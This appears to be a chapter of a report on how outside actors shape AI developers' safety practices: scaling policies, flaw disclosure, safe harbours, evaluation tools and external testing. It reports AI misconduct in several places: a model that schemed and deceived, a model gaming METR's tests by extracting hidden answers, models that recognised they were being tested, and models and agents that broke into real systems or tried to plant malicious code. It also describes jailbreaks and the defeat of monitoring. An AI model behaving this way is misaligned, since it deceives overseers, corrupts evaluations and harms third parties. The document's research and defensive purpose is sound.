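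The texts give each side some support. METR's original proposal did include an escape clause, as Karnofsky says. But Anthropic's first policy limited its own clause to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause only in 2024, to cover any rival about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The company's own words also supported reading the policy as a promise to stop alone. In its reply to the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part.

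Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0 but came to see it more positively. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that a candid report will not. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather it openly drop the promise than fall behind or use the escape clause while arguing that the added risk was small. They are less satisfied with the new reports, in which Anthropic still sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

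The original policy was always an incomplete example for other companies. Anthropic showed that level 3 safeguards were practical by building them, but it never showed that a leading developer could pause and survive. Rivals that copied the promise to pause were copying something nobody had tried.

### What rivals may copy next

Karnofsky has changed his mind about how one company's example influences others. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, which would then improve their conduct. He now expects that companies will adopt loose policies, that a few committed employees at one of them will do something good under those policies, and that rivals will feel pressure to match whatever is visible. On this view, the published Risk Reports matter more than the rule that requires them. The new view relies more on demonstration than the original plan did, since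 a rival can see a finished report and estimate the work needed to produce one.

In March 2026 Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer gave a structured explanation of why it went ahead with models that only its own staff used. They hoped that others would adopt Risk Reports, but feared that some would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened their commitments in 2025, so Anthropic's retreat cannot have caused those changes, though Google's may have made the retreat easier. New laws will make copying harder to detect. California already requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, so a rival that publishes one may only be obeying the law.

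Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times without restoring the old promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company from outside the board, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits Anthropic to delaying only under narrow conditions. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a model that can automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress, and there must be clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

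## Exposing flaws in software and in AI systems

METR could offer developers a policy design but could not make them use it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's product has more leverage, because publishing the flaw can embarrass the company and drive away customers. Security researchers began using this leverage against software makers in the early 1990s, and by 2010 Microsoft, their main target, had agreed to a version of the bargain they wanted. AI researchers have asked for a similar bargain since 2024 and have so far got only parts of it.

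### From open conflict to coordinated disclosure

In the early 1990s, people who found a security hole in a program could report it to CERT, a team at Carnegie Mellon University that issued warnings but often left out the details. In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw in full and discuss how to fix it. Supporters of this practice, which became known as full disclosure, argued that attackers already knew about many of the flaws, so secrecy mostly hurt the people defending their systems. Opponents replied that full disclosure armed attackers and amounted to extortion.

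Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* describes how these researchers came to focus on Microsoft, which at first mostly ignored them. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords. Microsoft was selling NT as a safer alternative to Unix, and insisted that the problem was "not a security flaw". That summer some of its staff met three of its loudest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One critic was encouraged, but another, Peiter Zatko, nearly walked out. The attacks on Microsoft's reputation grew more theatrical until 2002, when Bill Gates declared security the company's highest priority. Microsoft then hired some of its former enemies, including Window Snyder from the Boston hacker scene, who started a conference to bring in outside hackers.

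Meanwhile, some researchers had written rules for themselves. In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, partly because vendors kept protesting that "we were never given a chance", according to *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*. RFPolicy gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. The researcher could publish if the vendor stayed silent, but was expected to delay publication while the vendor worked on a fix if it replied and kept in touch. The rules were voluntary, but Rapoza (2003), in *Requiem for a Hacker*, was still recommending them to researchers three years later.

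Vendors also pushed back. In 2001 Microsoft called full disclosure "information anarchy" and helped form a group of companies to discourage it. In July 2002 a member of a research group called SNOsoft published a flaw in a Hewlett-Packard operating system. According to Netragard's *Responsible vs Irresponsible Disclosure*, Hewlett-Packard had known about the flaw for months and done nothing. Netragard's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the company threatened legal action, then backed down after a public outcry. Netragard is not a neutral source, because one of its staff co-founded SNOsoft. But the legal danger was serious enough to discourage others. When Rain Forest Puppy gave up public research in 2003, Rapoza sympathised, and pointed to new laws under which researchers could face charges for running standard security tools.

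The dispute intensified again in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it to Microsoft. Ormandy worked for Google but said he was acting on his own. He wrote that without a working demonstration "I would have been ignored", according to eWeek's *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters*. The next month, Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" (Prince, 2010, *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure*).

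In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris explained that "responsible" had become too loaded a word. She credited the new term to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation and quoted Chris Wysopal in support of it. Wysopal had belonged to L0pht, one of the groups that ridiculed Microsoft in the 1990s. This acknowledgement is good evidence of influence because it is specific and slightly inconvenient for Microsoft.

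The change was modest. Researchers were still expected to report a flaw privately and wait for the update, but details could now come out earlier if criminals were already exploiting the flaw. Microsoft described the policy as a renaming that also set out a process. The policy asked researchers to agree a timetable with the vendor, whereas RFPolicy had let them publish if the vendor failed to respond. Governments later adopted the practice too, and the Netherlands was among the first.

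### Why publication moved vendors

Under the earlier decision rule, publication gives a vendor more reason to repair a flaw because its reputation is at risk. Suppose a repair costs a vendor $2 million and saves it only $0.5 million, because its customers suffer most of the harm. The vendor then leaves the flaw alone. If publication of the unrepaired flaw would cost it another $3 million in lost trust, the repair leaves it $1.5 million better off than doing nothing.

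The notice period makes this threat more useful because it rewards the vendor for fixing the flaw in time. If researchers publish without warning, the vendor suffers the damage however quickly it works, and its customers are exposed until the fix is ready. A vendor can delay for years if researchers promise never to publish. Full disclosure therefore combined public pressure with a demonstration, which mattered because a working example leaves a vendor little room to deny that the flaw exists.

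It is harder to say how much the researchers contributed to Microsoft's change in 2002. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its products the year before, and it was competing with Unix for customers who cared about security. Goerzen and Coleman also mention the dotcom boom and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which both created work for security experts, but they doubt that hackers would have been trusted with that work if they hadn't campaigned earlier. Their full report, *Wearing Many Hats*, rests on archives and dozens of interviews, including some with hackers who naturally believe that they made a difference. Still, the worms would not explain why Microsoft hired its critics and eventually used their vocabulary. Gates's declaration came nine years after the founding of Bugtraq, and the new policy came eight years after that.

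### A safe harbour for AI researchers

Researchers can test Windows on their own computers. Most leading AI models run only on the developer's servers, so researchers need an account, which the developer can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) examined the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Their terms of service generally forbade users to bypass a model's safeguards, even to show that the safeguards were weak. Its authors knew of four developers that had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one co-author, an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work.

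Several developers already had safe harbours, which are promises not to punish or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith. But these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account, rather than models producing hate speech or dangerous instructions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

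Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and a court could judge whether they had. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not close their accounts. A company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, so universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or an independent body could hear appeals after a suspension. Researchers would report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

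A company's promise cannot protect anyone from criminal charges. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it is unclear how far this covers AI. Legal fears have also persisted since then in ordinary security work. *Above the Parapets* describes a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas of how anti-hacking law still deters researchers.

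The evidence that AI researchers are deterred is thinner. It comes mainly from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out anyone too worried to start. Over 350 researchers and advocates nevertheless signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

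### The parts of a flaw report

The campaign's next proposal, in 2025, dealt with what happens after a researcher finds something. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise its four parts:

1. A standard report, which identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates, and adds labels that help the developer decide how urgent it is.
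2. Legal wording that developers can copy to protect good-faith researchers.
3. Flaw bounties, which extend the rewards that companies pay for security bugs to problems of safety and trustworthiness.
4. A Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone affected and decide when the public should hear about it.

Unlike its software equivalents, the report form includes a question about how often the problem occurs, because a model can give a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time.

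This proposal is better designed to influence developers by example than the open letter is. A developer can copy the legal wording or the form at almost no expense. But no company can build the coordination centre alone, and each might prefer that its rivals' flaws became public rather than its own.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI made the clearest early concession. Longpre and colleagues say it extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, though they add that the scope was still ambiguous. The timing and the new wording make their account plausible, but it comes from the campaigners, not from OpenAI. The company, like several others, had also promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. And OpenAI may have wanted to look better than its rivals, since the paper was about to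 compare seven companies in public. Cohere was another partial exception, since it allowed researchers to attack its models but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but are not security vulnerabilities, such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent. The programme closely resembles the flaw bounties proposed a year earlier, but the announcement does not mention the campaign. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI accepts some jailbreaks through separate programmes on biological risk. Researchers must apply to join these and, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

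The most open channel at any of these companies came instead from government pressure. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 model after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. On 30 June Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had lifted the restrictions, and that researchers could now report possible cyber jailbreaks through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), anyone can take part without an NDA, publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

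These terms are close to what the campaign wanted. But the campaign had been asking for over two years, and Anthropic acted within weeks of a government order. Neither the government nor Amazon, one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, is a small actor. Anthropic may have taken the terms from the campaign, as companies that signed the Seoul commitments took theirs from earlier frameworks, but it could equally have taken them from ordinary software security.

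The table shows the state of the channels in August 2026, mostly as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it. Both test AI models, so they would benefit from better terms for testers.

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Most likely reason for recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and similar risks only, by application and under an NDA | Partly the 2024 campaign, by the campaigners' account |
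| Anthropic | Biological and similar risks by application and under an NDA; cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 open to all | Government restrictions, for the cyber channel |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No comparable change |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | No comparable change |
| SpaceXAI | An email address outside its bounty programme | No comparable change |

Anthropic's policy on ordinary security flaws supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but participants in its bounty for biological jailbreaks may not discuss even resolved cases without consent. The bounty pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and the company judges entries at its sole discretion, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute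 this difference between the cyber and biological rules to outside pressure. Tradition may also explain part of it, since security researchers have expected to publish since the 1990s, while biologists have no custom of publishing about weapons.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) offered its customers a ready-made Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some of its terms of service and support researchers whom third parties sue. It covers only systems the company owns or controls. These terms match much of the 2024 proposal. However, HackerOne had published a similar safe harbour for software in 2022, and the 2024 paper drew on HackerOne's work, so the similarity may come from a common source.

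HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the scheme. Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that does not commit it to the safe harbour.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

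A few prominent companies can give a misleading picture of an industry. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner listed as sellers of AI products. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies. They analysed the 48 that mentioned AI flaws, using archived copies to date 205 changes up to August 2025. They also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents and with academic research on AI security.

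They found that 36% of the vendors had no way to report a flaw and only 18% mentioned AI risks. They sorted the companies into three groups:

- Proactive vendors (46) explain which AI flaws they accept, or at least offer a separate channel for them.
- Silent vendors (115) accept reports but have not updated their policies to address AI.
- Restrictive vendors (103) either have no reporting channel or refuse reports about AI.

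The last group is less hostile than the label "restrictive" suggests, because only seven of its 103 companies explicitly refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel, and many may be young companies that have not yet set one up. Companies that make the underlying models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Safe harbours were also much more common in policies that mentioned AI (67%) than in those that didn't (18%), though companies with longer policies are more likely to include both.

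Even proactive vendors tend to accept reports of AI flaws only when the flaws resemble familiar security problems. They nearly always accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Google and Meta both exclude jailbreaks, although Piao and colleagues consider them among the nine most supportive vendors. Content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them.

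Disclosure policies also seem to have trailed both research and real incidents. Academics were asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and the incidents date back to 2012, but the first disclosure policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in 2018, and it excluded AI. Researchers published the first method of copying a model through its answers in 2016, but Google and Microsoft only began explicitly accepting reports of this problem in 2023. The gap was much shorter for prompt injection, in which hostile text overrides a model's instructions. Researchers studied related attacks in 2019, and the software company Asana said in 2020 that it would consider reports.

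Researchers may have influenced vendors, but this order of events could also mean that vendors waited until they sold products with these flaws. About 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies date from 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT made such products common. Three of the most supportive vendors also say they follow government-backed commitments such as those made at the White House. Piao and colleagues warn that the comparison is imprecise, because the incidents come largely from news reports and companies may have accepted AI flaws under general wording or in private programmes. Their data also end before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber channel.

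### Why AI flaws fit the software model poorly

A software maker can usually correct the faulty code and send out an update. An AI developer has no equivalent line of code to correct, so it has to retrain the model or add a filter, and neither is certain to work. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. OpenAI has excluded such problems from its security bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google has said that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If they are right, developers can meet deadlines for fixing particular jailbreaks, but a deadline cannot force them to make a model that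 nobody can jailbreak.

People also disagree about how serious an AI flaw is. The US government thought the Amazon report serious enough to restrict access to Fable 5. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities. It concluded that the technique had revealed nothing uniquely dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but no one could settle the dispute with an agreed severity scale, as security specialists can for ordinary software bugs.

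Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Ratings depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easily attackers can find it and turn it into an attack. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that helps find a serious software vulnerability could rate highly when no other tool can find that vulnerability, and zero once every scanner can. The rating of a jailbreak that a researcher reports as critical may therefore fall as other tools improve, even if the developer has fixed nothing. Most developers also grade reports themselves by unpublished criteria, and have reason to grade them low.

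The larger difficulty is that researchers often cannot threaten to publish the flaw, as they could with Microsoft. Publishing a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon could help somebody build one, so a responsible researcher will keep it secret whatever the developer does. The developer knows this and has less to fear from ignoring the report. An NDA can remove the rest of the threat by stopping researchers from revealing even that they found a flaw. Moussouris, who wrote Microsoft's announcement in 2010, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers should keep harmful details secret but be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and to inform governments and other affected developers. This would restore some of the pressure on developers with less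 risk to the public.

The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so it matters that other developers are informed. If one company fixes the flaw and the researcher then publishes it, the other companies' users are exposed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that reporting a flaw to everyone is slow. The forms had between seven and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Only three systems let people report anonymously.

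Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built a free tool that turns one set of answers, with only six required fields, into a report for many recipients. Reports can go to CERT's coordination centre, whose specialists can then arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The tool puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice, so developers can see what a standard report looks like before deciding whether to accept one. But Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it in July as a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Researchers still have to download the report and send it to any others themselves.

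## Free safety tools and tests by outsiders

The flaw-reporting tool that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built is one of many attempts to spread a practice by giving away software that does part of the work. Such software lowers the cost of following the practice, which is the term in the decision rule that a small actor can most easily change. It also makes results easier to compare, because everyone who runs it measures the same thing in much the same way. Its makers choose what it measures and its default settings, and most users keep the defaults, so those choices become part of their routine.

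### How Signal's encryption reached a billion people

The best-known precedent is an encryption protocol for messaging. Open Whisper Systems, a small group led by the programmer Moxie Marlinspike, developed it in 2013 and 2014 for its own messaging app, and later named both the protocol and the app Signal. Each phone creates secret keys, which it keeps, and matching public keys, which it puts on a server. The sender's phone combines its secret keys with the recipient's public keys to compute a secret that only the two phones share. The phones derive a new key from this secret for every message, so someone who steals today's key cannot use it to read last month's conversation. The company that runs the server passes on the messages but cannot read them.

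On 18 November 2014, Open Whisper Systems announced that WhatsApp had built the protocol into its Android app, at first only for text messages between two people. On 5 April 2016, WhatsApp extended it to group chats, calls and photos on every kind of phone. By then the app had more than a billion users, and the encryption was on by default.

WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, wrote on the company's blog that they wanted to protect people's conversations from criminals, hackers and oppressive governments. Koum added that the matter was personal because he grew up in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. The company's technical paper named the Signal Protocol and its designers, which confirms where the method came from.

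It is less certain that WhatsApp needed the example. Apple had encrypted iMessage similarly since 2011, and Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in June 2013. According to Cade Metz's report in *Wired* in April 2016, Koum and Acton began adding encryption in 2013 and redoubled their efforts after Marlinspike contacted them the next year. WhatsApp would probably have encrypted something anyway, but the free protocol and help from the people who wrote it likely made the encryption stronger and brought it sooner. Government requests cannot explain the change, because officials were pushing against encryption. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested an executive of Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, because WhatsApp had not handed over users' messages. WhatsApp also gave up little by adopting the protocol, since it did not sell advertising based on what people wrote.

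Other companies adopted the protocol but decided for themselves which of its makers' choices to keep. Facebook Messenger and Google's Allo left out the most important one, encryption by default. Both added the protocol in 2016 as a mode that users had to switch on, and Messenger began encrypting personal chats by default only in December 2023. WhatsApp didn't let users encrypt their backups until 2021, so for five years copies of their conversations could sit unprotected on Apple's or Google's servers.

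### Two free tools for testing models

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a nonprofit. In 2021 it released the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs standard tests on language models. One such test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The harness downloads the questions and turns each into a prompt containing the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Users can add a few solved questions at the start as examples. The harness checks the probability the model assigns to each letter, so the model does not have to write anything. It counts the most probable letter as the model's answer and reports the share of correct answers with a margin of error.

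Seemingly trivial details can change a model's score. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored about 64% on MMLU in one program and 49% in the harness. At the time, the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, not just the letters. EleutherAI then changed its version. Scores from a shared tool are therefore comparable only when people run the same version with the same settings.

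The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released Inspect in May 2024 for anyone to use and modify. Inspect can run multiple-choice tests too, but it is better suited to tests in which a model acts over many steps. A run of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, goes roughly like this:

1. Inspect loads an exercise, which consists of instructions for the model and a secret string of text that the model has to find.
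2. It starts a sandbox, an isolated set of simulated computers that includes the one the model should break into.
3. It sends the instructions to the model, runs each command the model writes and returns the output, until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.
4. It compares the answer with the secret string and marks the exercise as solved or failed.
5. It saves a full record of the run, so that a person can check whether the model solved the exercise or found a way to cheat.

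A company could write all this itself, but a university group would struggle to. With Inspect, the group can spend its time on the exercises instead.

### Who uses the tools, and for what

Most documented use of the harness is for research. EleutherAI's code repository lists Nvidia and Cohere among the organisations that use the harness internally. Apple used it to report results for its OpenELM models in 2024, and Hugging Face ran a public leaderboard of open models on it from 2023 to 2025. Meta, one of the dominant developers, has published instructions for reproducing its Llama 3 scores with the harness, but warns that they are not its official method because its internal testing code is private.

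Inspect, a British government tool, has come closer to release decisions and now contributes to American companies' release documents. In 2025 Google DeepMind published Inspect tasks that test whether models can act stealthily and understand their own situation, and it used the same tests to assess Gemini 2.5 under its frontier safety framework. In October that year Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect in which one model probes another for misbehaviour. The next month Anthropic used Petri to compare Claude Opus 4.5 with rivals' models in that model's system card. The nonprofit METR, which also contributes to such documents, moved its own tests to Inspect in January 2026.

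None of this is evidence that a result from a free tool has delayed a release. Signal's protocol protects every message sent with it, whereas a test only produces a number, and the company decides what number would be too dangerous. The number itself also depends on judgement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

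### How outsiders gained access

An outside tester can run Inspect on any model it has access to, but only the developer can provide access before release. METR's team first tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, and described this work in March 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from then until September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without their developers' involvement.

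Governments also began by asking companies to let them test their models. Leading companies agreed at the British summit in November 2023, and the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to American reviews before release, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

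In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card and said it had seen similar behaviour itself and had largely corrected it in later versions. The advice came close to a veto, but only on a version that Anthropic was going to replace anyway. In February 2026 Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model recognised the tests as tests so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without far more work.

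METR's findings usually reach system cards in a milder form. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026. It drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for the system card. The opening pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) say that external testing was "consistent with" the company's conclusion that the model remains far from replacing its researchers. METR's summary says its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, but someone who reads only the opening pages could easily mistake the testing for an audit.

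### The terms METR accepted

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. The table compares these terms with those of METR's later work.

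| METR's work in 2026 | What METR received | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models and private information | Remove its own private information, but not veto the report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve the whole post |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of access | Review and edit the summary |
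| AI research at Anthropic, October | Extensive private information | Remove private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

Companies could also leave the pilot without an announcement if they had not yet approved any private information for the report. We therefore know that the four named companies stayed to the end, but we don't know whether any others started. SpaceXAI is the only one of the five dominant developers missing from the list, and outsiders cannot tell whether it refused, left or was never invited.

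A developer's right to remove information from a report can matter as much as a right to edit it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, and it may even be good for safety, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

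METR asked readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 review as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information. In this case, OpenAI checked the post only for confidential material, under an informal understanding, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### When access stopped

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after incidents it had disclosed on 30 July, and had already resumed them. Other outside testing seems to have continued, since METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, after ten business days of access. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the security group disclose.io, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had "paused external safety testing"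 just as OpenAI and Google announced models with strong hacking abilities, but the pause came earlier and applied only to cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic had good reason to pause, because in three incidents Claude models running without their cybersecurity safeguards had reached the internet through a mistake in an outside tester's setup and broken into real computer systems. In this case, the developer set a standard for the small actors. Testers of such models now have to commit to running them without internet access by default, checking beforehand that the sandbox holds and that the exercise is solvable, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring each run so that they can stop it. The UK institute had given its models internet access on purpose and recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project.

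The UK institute then lost access for other reasons. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, and Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, asked why this one was different. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations. The refusal came about a month after the institute published its embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, but there is no evidence that the findings caused the refusal.

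Later that month the White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On 12 October Britain announced that its institute would keep its early access after all. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan reports that no other state-run tester of frontier models has as much money, but the institute's access still depended on two companies and a foreign government.

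### Whether evaluators have any leverage

Critics object that an evaluator who needs a company's permission will be careful not to annoy it. METR's account of its pilot partly supports this. METR wrote that needing good relationships with companies affected the silent exit option and how hard it resisted removals. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices can be defended, but readers cannot tell what a bolder evaluator would have published.

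Money is less of a problem than access. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money it can afford to lose a partner, but it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models.

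Even with full access, outside evaluators would lack agreed standards for judging risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without agreed standards, an evaluator can offer an informed opinion, but a company can ignore that more easily than a failed test.

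Supporters of voluntary testing reply that published reviews create an expectation that makes it awkward for companies to go without one. There is some evidence for this. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the claim based on other evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR published this criticism and expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

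Anthropic did not punish METR for the first review. By October it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and it was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. One practice has spread to a rival. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI. Companies now also mention their evaluators to customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR near the top of the page, before it describes what the model can do. The press coverage of Mythos 5.1 also suggests that people now expect outside tests, since a company's decision to skip a voluntary one would not otherwise be news.

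The timing makes it hard to attribute the new access to published reviews alone. After METR's first review and before the new access, the July incidents occurred, Anthropic publicly called for slower development, and companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Any of these could have led Anthropic to grant more access. But METR had already spent more than three years testing models and working out terms with developers, so when the companies needed an outside evaluator, they had one available whose methods they knew.

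## Comparative scores of developers

METR needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model, but anyone can compare what companies have already made public. A performance index is a public rating or ranking of organisations by an outside body, like the hygiene ratings in restaurant windows. A small actor can run one with a few staff and no access to the companies' servers. The actor hopes that companies will change their conduct to avoid scoring below their competitors.

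### From indicators to a ranking

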